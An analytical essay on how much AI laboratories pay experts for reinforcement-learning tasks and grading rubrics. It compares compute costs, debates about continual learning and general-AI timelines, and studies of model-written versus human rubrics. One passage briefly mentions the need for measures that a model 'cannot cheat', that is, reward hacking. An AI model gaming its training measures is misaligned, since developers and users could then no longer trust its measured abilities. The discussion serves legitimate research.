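The $15 is what customers paid in August 2025 for a million tokens of output from Grok 4, a model from xAI. Erdil and colleagues use it because a chip used for training could instead be serving customers at that price. An attempt at SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, took about 20,000 tokens, and attempts at the newest training tasks took about 100,000. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens for 2026. They also assumed that a laboratory uses each task five times, across experiments and the final training run, which brings the total to $2,400. With the shorter attempts of 2025, the same formula gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This matches their advice that paying much less than $500 for a task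 was already inefficient.

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has $2.5 million to spend and each task uses $2,400 of compute. If it pays experts $100 per task, it can afford 1,000 tasks. If it pays them $1,000, it can afford about 735, roughly a quarter fewer, but the experts can put ten times as much work into each one. Erdil and colleagues compare paying experts $100 for such a task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

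They predicted that within about a year laboratories would prefer quality to quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their most important models. They expected spending per task to rise in proportion to compute after that, and laboratories to move from large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a set of tasks. By 2026 Foody was quoting prices from $50 to $10,000, so some tasks had reached the predicted range, though the typical price is unclear from those figures.

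The argument makes a strong case that $100 is too little, but it does not show that a laboratory should spend as much on a task as on the compute. That depends on how much better a task becomes when its authors have more money. Suppose a task's training value grows as d^r, where d is the amount spent on writing it and r is a number between 0 and 1. If compute costs c per task and every additional task is as useful as the last, the best use of a fixed budget is:

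d = c × r ÷ (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, doubling the spending on a task makes it 41% more valuable, and the laboratory should spend $2,400 on a task that uses $2,400 of compute. When r is 0.1, doubling the spending adds only 7%, and the laboratory should spend about $267. In both cases, spending on tasks rises in proportion to compute, as Mechanize predicted, if r stays constant. If r falls because a third or fourth reviewer finds nothing left to correct, spending on tasks will grow more slowly than spending on compute. Erdil and colleagues do not measure r, so their figures are much better evidence for the cost of the compute than for the right price of a task.

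### What happens when the assumptions change

Even the compute cost is uncertain, because it is a product of several rough estimates. The table shows how the cost changes when each estimate is varied alone and when three are varied together.

| Assumptions | Compute per run | Compute over all uses |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $480 | $2,400 |
| Compute costs a third of the list price | $160 | $800 |
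| 16 attempts per task, not 64 | $120 | $600 |
| Two uses, not five | $480 | $960 |
| One-third price, 16 attempts and two uses | $40 | $80 |
| 2 million tokens per attempt | $1,920 | $9,600 |
| 5,000 tokens per attempt | $4.80 | $24 |

The list price includes the seller's margin, so it is the right measure only if the laboratory could have sold all that extra computing to customers at full price. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that companies' actual costs could easily be three times lower.

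The figure of 64 attempts per task also looks doubtful. Erdil and colleagues attribute it to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but the R1-Zero run used 16, and it was the earlier DeepSeekMath experiments that used 64. The difference may not matter much, since a run that makes 16 attempts at a task and returns to it four times in total also makes 64.

Reuse depends on what the laboratory has bought. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each, and that buyers pay for each site once and keep it for future models. A website can host many tasks, so it stays useful after a model has mastered some of them, whereas a single rubric stops being useful once the model reliably meets every criterion. This puts the two companies' arguments in some tension, because the faster models master their tasks, as Foody expects, the fewer uses a laboratory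 gets from each task and the less it makes sense to pay for it.

In Mercor's demonstration, a training run on 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of compute, or $278 per task, according to Sequoia Capital's transcript. Five such runs would cost about $1,390 per task, the same order of magnitude as Mechanize's estimate. But Foody also gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task. At that price, the 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, about seven times the cost of compute for one run. A company training a modest model for its own use may therefore spend more on experts than on compute, unless it can reuse the tasks or buy a ready-made set that Mercor has also sold to others.

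The last row of the table matters most for rubrics, because many expert-written rubrics grade a single written answer, such as the reply to the parent with the feverish baby, whereas Mechanize builds long software tasks. Even with some reasoning beforehand, 5,000 tokens is a generous length for that reply, and 64 attempts would cost under $5. An hour of a physician's time costs far more than the compute for all five uses. Expensive rubrics for short questions like this one therefore have to be justified by the value of better answers to a very large number of users, as in Foody's example of the poet, and not by the price of compute. Mechanize's argument does apply to rubrics for long projects, in which a model works through a folder of documents for hours, and the industry is moving towards those.

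### Better tasks and the pace of progress

Some people who expect very capable AI within a few years took the argument further. They thought that laboratories had so far trained on poor tasks and that progress would jump once good ones arrived. Greenblatt (2025) doubted this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, published two weeks after the Mechanize essay. He expected better tasks to drive a substantial part of the next year or two of progress, but he considered such improvements "already priced into the existing trend".

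The trend he had in mind is the growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long the same tasks take skilled people. He argued that a steady trend like this is the sum of many advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, and that it would slow without a supply of them. Better tasks probably accounted for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements in tasks should continue the trend rather than accelerate it. That would still be dramatic, since the trend implied that within about three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

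One objection is that laboratories had just begun to take the quality of tasks seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the people and money for improving tasks would have to come from other research that was nearly as productive. Another objection is that companies had been making mistakes in their largest training runs and would soon stop. He thought they would always make some, because each run is bigger than the last, and that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would amount to only about half a year of progress.

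Greenblatt's own estimates of spending were nonetheless high. A large AI company that spent a twentieth of its budget on training tasks could easily spend $1 billion, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that over the following year. Foody said some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, or 600,000 a year, which is within Greenblatt's range.

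In the comments, a reader called jsd pointed Greenblatt to the Mechanize essay. Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated the likely spending on an average task by a factor of ten or more. He had assumed that each attempt would cost between $0.10 and $1, whereas Mechanize's numbers imply $7.50. jsd replied that 500,000 tokens was not especially long, since attempts at hard programming tasks often run into the millions. Greenblatt answered that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, and that list prices exceed real costs. He also expected spending on tasks to be about a tenth of spending on training compute, because laboratories have an established way to buy more chips but no equivalent for good tasks. He could accept Mechanize's figure for some of the best tasks, but not for typical ones.

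This reply points to a real difficulty for the view that rubrics can grow alongside compute. Money can buy chips from suppliers that already make them in enormous numbers, but recruiting experts and checking their work takes time. Mercor's growth since then suggests that the constraint is looser than Greenblatt thought. Foody put its output at 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 people working full time. That is a small part of the world's professional workforce.

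Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, questioned the timing. He wrote that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic took about a year and a half to produce a comparable model and Google took more than two years. He therefore didn't expect companies to start doing this newer kind of reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027. If he was right, the progress of 2025 did not yet include most of the benefit, contrary to what Greenblatt's argument assumes.

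Progress was then faster than Greenblatt had expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he noted that the length of tasks on METR's measure had doubled about every three and a half months during 2025. He nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. This speed-up counts against his forecast of steady progress, but it is weak evidence for the theory about better tasks. He became more confident in reinforcement learning generally, but the main reasons he gave were stronger new models, demonstrations on very large software projects, the prospect of bigger training runs and better software for organising a model's work.

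Greenblatt's impression in 2026 was that models had improved most on software tasks that they can easily check themselves, because they can write tests, find their errors and keep correcting them. They were much weaker on tasks that a laboratory can grade during training but the model cannot easily check, and only somewhat weaker again on tasks that are hard for anyone to grade. An expert-written rubric mostly helps with the last group, by letting a laboratory grade work that it previously could not. The model doesn't have the rubric when a customer asks for a legal memo, so it still can't easily check its work. If Greenblatt is right, buying rubrics for every profession could bring steady gains in each without repeating the leap in programming.

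## The view that buying skills one at a time shows models cannot learn for themselves

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of interviews with AI researchers, thinks the laboratories' purchases show that their models cannot learn a job by doing it. A laboratory that buys one set of tasks from bankers, another from lawyers and another from consultants is teaching professions one at a time, which he thinks would be unnecessary if its models could learn on the job.

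### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that expecting general AI within a few years conflicts with favouring the current expansion of reinforcement learning. By general AI he means a system that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In his view, if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them beforehand to browse the web or build a financial model in Excel, because they could learn those skills when a job called for them. If they won't, general AI is not near, because no laboratory can foresee everything a job requires.

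A model's weights currently stay fixed after its developer finishes training it. The model can use what a user shows it during a session, but it keeps none of that afterwards, however often it does the same work. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

Patel compares the models with human recruits, who never go through a special phase of rehearsing every program they might one day need. He also describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that the training would suit only the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need training of its own. He estimates that a worker does a hundred things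 a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day.

Automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so he also takes the laboratories' spending on such skills as a hint that they expect models to go on learning poorly.

### Progress that somebody paid for

Patel's essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had made a similar argument that August. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, claims that a large part of algorithmic progress is really better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says the term is probably a misnomer, because it includes better data.

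Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills people test. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. He thinks the improving scores reflect "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions, answers and reasoning.

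Buying skills one at a time reminded Millidge of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI for which specialists turned their thinking directly into code, whereas they now supply examples. He took the effort required as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, so he expected general AI somewhat later than before. He also doubted that covering every human skill this way would be affordable or quick, or would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

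Millidge says that he offers no detailed evidence and that the argument is "theoretically just vibes". He proposed combining old and new training recipes with old and new data, at the same computing budget, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind, covering 2019 to 2025. The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

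The result favours Millidge, with two reservations. The models were very small, and filtering out poor text may matter less for large ones. Some improvements to models also help only at scale, so a small experiment would undercount them. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to improvements of this kind. More importantly for rubrics, the experiment compared public collections of text, mostly from the web, and included no expert-written data, so Millidge's claim about paid experts still rests on his experience in the field.

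### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, had raised a related doubt in a November 2025 interview, which Patel (2025) published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models did so well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

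One of Sutskever's explanations is about how developers choose training material. They pretrained models on all the text they could get, so they didn't have to choose. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to include, and he thinks they take ideas, probably unintentionally, from the tests on which they want a new model to look good. If the resulting skills also carry over poorly to other work, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

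Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree. He considers it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them.

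In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so his "close to a million fold" describes the top of the range. He doubts that evolution explains the difference, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Larger models learn more from each example, but he calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same performance only about tenfold.

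Training on tasks and rubrics also costs money. Patel writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts producing examples, rubrics and explanations, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He gives no source for that figure, but the job listings he points to, such as one for people who convert old documents into polished Word files, show how narrow the purchased skills can be.

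Sutskever's example of the two bugs is now dated. By April 2026, Greenblatt was reporting that models could often complete very large software projects if the results were easy to check. But laboratories have the most training tasks in programming, so progress there is weak evidence about whether skills spread to fields with few tasks.

### Skills that pay for themselves first

Patel himself raised an objection to one half of the dilemma, the claim that preparation is pointless if models will soon learn for themselves. Even if a model could learn a skill on the job, teaching it once during training may be more efficient than having every customer teach it again. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company.

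Buying the tasks can make sense for a laboratory even if it expects models to learn law on the job a year later. At Foody's example price, the tasks and computing in Mercor's demonstration would cost about $4.1 million together. If the improved model brought in an extra $1 million of profit a month, the laboratory would recover its money in a little over four months.

This weakens Patel's inference from the laboratories' behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory privately expects on-the-job learning within two years. If the laboratory would be 90% likely to buy the tasks in that case, and certain to buy them otherwise, then seeing the purchase lowers the observer's estimate only to about 47%. The spending is good evidence that laboratories don't expect such learning within a few months, but much weaker evidence about what they expect by 2028.

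Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, replies more bluntly that laboratories use reinforcement learning because it clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't. He also asks what would happen to lessons learned on the fly when a new model replaces the old one every two months. A reader's comment on the December essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that OpenAI had hired former Wall Street staff to write training material because it wanted specialised products for high-paying customers soon, and that this need not be its route to general AI.

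By the time he wrote his "black hole" essay, Patel had largely changed his mind. He wrote that AI laboratories can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. That works for the common parts of accounting or programming, but not for the biologist's slides, where the cost would fall on the few users in one biology laboratory, so the dilemma still mostly holds for such work.

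### Whether many skills add up to a general one

Others reject the choice Patel offers, because they think training on enough separate tasks will produce a good learner. If they are right, the need to buy skills today doesn't show that general AI is far off. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel describes this argument as the laboratories' main research bet. The bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will teach a model to keep working for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters point to language processing, where researchers studied many supposedly fundamental problems separately until large models trained on enough text overcame them together.

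On this view, a model may not need to change its weights on the job. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a model with a large enough context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) could take in all six months at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds something close to this position. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel (2026) asked him whether reinforcement learning was supposed to teach skills or the ability to learn, and Amodei answered that he had held the same hypothesis about scaling since 2017. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as seeing plenty of generalisation already. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, and adds that models often work well outside what they were trained on, though less well than within it.

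Amodei may also accept the other half of the dilemma. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts his optimism that researchers will soon solve continual learning with the doubts of Patel and Sutskever. If he is right, the skills that laboratories prepare will not be useful for long, and his company's purchases make sense only if they pay for themselves quickly.

Patel's doubts begin with computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites. Progress has been slower there than in programming, even though it is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop. He suggests that, besides a way to check results, a model needs to be able to repeat the same task thousands of times under identical conditions. A lab can copy a software project for a thousand simultaneous attempts, but Amazon would block a thousand agents testing its checkout, so labs have to build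 imitation sites.

Patel asks how anyone would train a model to win court cases, build a business or get a candidate elected, when the result may take months or years and happens only once. Expert-written rubrics partly solve this problem, because a model can write the same legal brief a thousand times and a judge model can grade every version. But those grades reflect what a lawyer expects to persuade a court, rather than how the court rules. Rubrics can turn the written parts of such work into training tasks. The rest still has to come from experience or from skills that carry over from other tasks.

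Patel also noticed a remark by Amodei that models can perform worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. He reasons that if training on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, training on office work is unlikely to prepare it to build a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It is weak evidence, because handling long inputs is a narrower technical problem than applying a skill in a new field.

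Sutskever's point about choosing the data is a more serious problem for the comparison with language processing. Pretraining drew on almost everything people had written, including text from fields nobody had thought to prepare for. Rubrics exist only where somebody commissioned them, so even a very large collection could leave out the fields its buyers overlooked.

Another reader of the December essay proposed settling the matter by testing whether models trained on more of these tasks learn unfamiliar ones faster after release, without further training. Gains on related tests would not be enough, since a model can improve at similar work without learning faster. Patel calls the outcome an open empirical question, even if spending rose from billions of dollars to a trillion.

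### Automating AI research first

The reply that eventually swayed Patel is that a laboratory may not need to cover every profession. It could train models in the few skills that AI research requires, then have millions of copies of the resulting researcher work out how to learn efficiently. General AI could then be near even though today's models learn badly, which contradicts the other half of the dilemma. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that optimists expect training the AI researcher to be the easy step because software can check code and the experts needed to design the training already work at the laboratories.

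In December 2025 Patel compared the plan to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem researchers had worked on for most of a century. He expected general AI in a decade or two, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

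On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He had changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where models had gone from failing at school competitions to producing a solution, announced by OpenAI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. They had done this without showing much ability to ask important new questions, but Patel argued that this limitation matters less in AI research, where laboratories want a training recipe that works and care little for theory. He also cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, which METR judged was mostly due to Anthropic's own use of AI.

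His opinion of how well models learn has changed much less. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that he had spent a year and a half arguing that missing basic learning abilities limit what models can do, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot work as his video editor. He still thinks models have this weakness, but he no longer concludes from it that general AI is far away.

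Patel's new position depends on whether AI research can do without the expert data that he and Millidge had emphasised. Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody must first turn vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat. She said this takes data and training tasks, which she considers most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that researchers already have good general measures, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited the pretraining experiment and said that public datasets had improved mainly through better methods of filtering text and making synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without help from other professions.

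His answer on data is the weaker of the two. The experiment did not cover expert-written material, reinforcement learning, or methods of making synthetic text, though its own report says that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. An automated researcher could improve the filtering of web text without knowing what a good diagnosis looks like. It would still need physicians for that unless it found a much more efficient way to learn, and whether it can is the point in dispute.

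Others doubt the speed of the process. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He also credits Sutskever with being early, in some ways, to declare a new era of research.

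Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's case for expensive tasks, debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in late November 2026. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's dilemma is a problem only for people who expect general AI soon, and if Erdil's dates are right, laboratories could keep buying skills for well over a decade.

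## The view that models will write the rubrics themselves

Laboratories could also stop buying expert-written rubrics long before models learn a job by doing it, because models might be able to write the rubrics themselves. A rubric is a page or two of text, which language models produce very cheaply. Some researchers therefore expect laboratories to hire physicians and lawyers to write criteria only temporarily. They think models will draft the rubrics, with experts supplying at most some examples, reference answers or corrections.

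*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists dependence on manual expertise among the main obstacles to using rubrics widely, and its method uses no experts. Zhu and colleagues paid about $180 in model fees to produce 9,064 research questions with rubrics, or two cents each. The cheapest task that Foody has quoted costs $50. The disagreement is about how much quality a laboratory gives up for this saving. The two experiments that test this most directly seem to conflict. In one, a medical model trained with rubrics drafted by a language model did about as well as one trained with rubrics drafted by physicians. In the other, judge models picked the better of two answers about 27 percentage points more often when they used human rubrics.

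### Drafting criteria from a reference answer

The medical experiment is part of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the Scale AI paper that turned weighted criteria into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues found few human-written rubrics to train on, so they had OpenAI's models write them. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. For each question, the model was given a reference answer and produced a list of criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The medical rubrics contain about 155,000 criteria. By comparison, physicians wrote all 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations.

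One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the patient should get only part of the full dose. The criteria are sensible, but they come almost entirely from the reference answer, so if its dose were wrong, training would reward the wrong dose.

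When the reference answer has little detail, the model has to supply the rest of the rubric. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them came from the wording of the question and the model's training. One criterion, worth 4 points, requires the answer to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", a misspelling of emulsifiers that the model copied from the question. Gunjal and colleagues write that the reference answers came from experts or stronger language models, so some of the "expert" material may not have come from a person.

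They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the single mark for the whole rubric implicit aggregation. They found the fixed weights of the sum hard to tune. They mainly compared their method with a simple rating, in which the same judge marked each answer out of ten without a rubric. In an early version of the paper, implicit aggregation scored 0.3194 on HealthBench and the simple rating scored 0.2489, a gain of about seven percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. The model trained with implicit aggregation still earned less than a third of the available credit. In the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues reported gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science.

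That comparison shows that rubrics help, but it doesn't test model-written rubrics against expert-written ones. To do that, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations that already had physicians' rubrics and held out another 1,000 for testing.

| What the model trained on | Score on the HealthBench test |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers to imitate, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
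| Simple rating out of ten | 23.9% |
| Rating out of ten against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because the test uses rubrics from the same collection, but they still scored about a point lower than the model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers. That gap is too small to show that o3-mini writes better criteria than doctors do, since what appears to be the same recipe scored 37.2% instead of 35.9% in another comparison in the paper. The two seem to have done equally well.

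The model-written rubrics still drew on expert knowledge through the reference answers, and scored about four points lower without them. Physicians could therefore write only a good answer instead of a complete rubric. Surge AI's experts already write such an answer before they start on the criteria. The table also suggests that the answer is much more useful as the basis for a rubric than as an example to imitate.

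Gunjal and colleagues found that a model seemed to be bad at writing one kind of criterion, the pitfall, which penalizes a mistake. Removing all the pitfalls from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that writing a useful pitfall takes a person with experience in the field, who knows which mistakes a model is likely to make and which of them do harm. The penalty for recommending aspirin in the fever example is a pitfall.

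### Leaving the experts out

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general conversation. In the first of three stages, several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft a rubric from the question, a sample answer and a list of principles. The researchers include the sample answer because models that see only the question tend to write generic criteria. In the second stage, a model merges the drafts, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, so that the rubric depends less on what any one model overlooks.

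The third stage makes the rubric harder. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For a programming question, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle an unusual input without slowing down. The harder criteria help because a rubric can't distinguish between answers that all meet it. Even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones trained in the study, earned only about 60% of the available points. But the added criteria come from existing models' best answers, so they can require little that no model has done.

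The most useful test of this method reused the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 once on the original rubrics and once on new ones their method produced for the same questions. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. The gain has several possible causes. Newer models wrote the new rubrics, the process had more stages, and the medical rubrics in the collection average more than 30 criteria, compared with 7.5 in the Scale AI set.

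With an extra stage of fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, the model reached 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. But its reinforcement learning used only medical questions, whereas GPT-5 is a general model. The version that Li and colleagues trained on science questions scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, against GPT-5's 85.7. Their results show that automatic rubrics have improved a great deal since GPT-4o wrote them, but not how they now compare with expert ones, because Li and colleagues did not train a version on physicians' rubrics.

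Most methods for generating rubrics with a model start with a question and prompt the model to list what a good answer should contain. The question reveals little about what evidence exists, so the list relies on guesses and leaves things out. DeepRubric, a system from Zhu and colleagues, finds the evidence first and writes the question last.

The process starts with a topic from Wikipedia or from a collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the topic into a broad question, a search program retrieves documents, and the model divides the question into narrower ones. It keeps only the narrower questions that the documents can answer and divides those again, up to three levels deep. The resulting tree has about 55 questions on average. The model then works up from the narrowest questions to write one research question that covers the material and a rubric of about seven criteria. Roughly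 three-fifths of the criteria check facts against particular documents, and the rest check comparison or reasoning. GPT-5.1 then reviews each question and its rubric. It dropped 7.9% of these pairs and revised 91.5%.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the tree helped by keeping the training questions fixed and changing only the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the model trained with the full method averaged 67.1 across three tests of research reports. The average was 64.8 when a model wrote the rubrics from the question alone, and 63.3 when the rubric-writing model could also search for documents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, the full method averaged 67.0, so the result did not depend on using the stronger model as the reviewer.

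They also tested the rubrics without training a model. They copied 750 reports and changed three to five facts, such as dates or names, in each copy. A judge using the tree rubrics failed to score the original above the altered copy in 46 cases, compared with 99 when it used rubrics written after a search. Tying each criterion to a document therefore removed about half of these errors.

The method works because the system can choose questions to fit the evidence. A laboratory that wants a model to answer the questions clients ask their lawyers can't choose its questions this way. The documents also have to contain what a good answer needs, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and scientific papers may not be enough for clinical, legal or private company research. Laboratories hire experts in these fields, and Foody argued that much of the knowledge in law is not written down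 anywhere.

### What RubricBench measured

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions, tested the writing of criteria without training any model. It used 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had already marked the better answer. Each pair had to be difficult in at least one way. For example, the worse answer might be better formatted or at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or the request might contain unstated requirements.

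Nine annotators wrote rubrics of two to ten yes-or-no criteria. They saw only the request, so they could not write criteria to favour one answer. Two annotators worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. A judge model then chose the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows four of the seven models.

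| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from the human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Some judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive.

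A further test on 100 pairs confirms that the rubrics were the main problem, since accuracy fell with Gemini's rubrics whether a person or Gemini did the judging. Human evaluators were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with Gemini's. When Gemini did the judging, the figures were 83% and 54%.

In some of the errors, the model's rubric missed a problem with the request itself. One user asked, in effect, what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted a program to translate every database query from one language to another, which is not feasible. The human rubric rewarded an answer that said so and handled a limited set, while the model's rubric favoured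 one that falsely claimed to cover everything. Surge AI's writers try to prevent this kind of mistake by restating what the user wants before they draft criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. They call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion the annotators left out could still be good. Even so, the figures resemble Foody's guess that about half the criteria a strong model wrote for its own mistakes might be wrong.

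### Checking Surge AI's account

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI cite RubricBench in support of expert-written rubrics. They say that human rubrics lead by roughly 27 points with the same judge, and that more synthetic rubrics bring diminishing returns while human rubrics keep improving results. Both claims match the RubricBench paper, though the lead ranges from 22 to 28 points depending on the model. A reader thinking about training data could easily misunderstand the claim about the quantity of rubrics.

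RubricBench varied the number of criteria or rubrics the judge consults on a single decision. Going from 4 model-written rubrics to 32 took GPT-4o-mini from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini 3 Flash almost unchanged at about 57%. When Zhang and colleagues used random subsets of the criteria in human rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. Most of the human rubrics have four to six criteria, so adding criteria mainly restored missing parts of a finished rubric. This doesn't show that a laboratory gains more from buying its 100,000th human rubric than from generating another synthetic one. Zhu and colleagues found that doubling the amount of synthetic training data and training for longer raised their average from 68.3 to 69.4.

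The annotators also differed from the experts whom training-data firms supply. They were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, with experience evaluating language models. Chat and programming made up 60% of the pairs. The study therefore compares models with careful people who know how to write criteria, and provides little evidence about physicians or bankers. This makes it a weaker argument for paying expert rates, but it also makes the models' failure more striking, because many of the criteria they missed required common sense more than a professional qualification.

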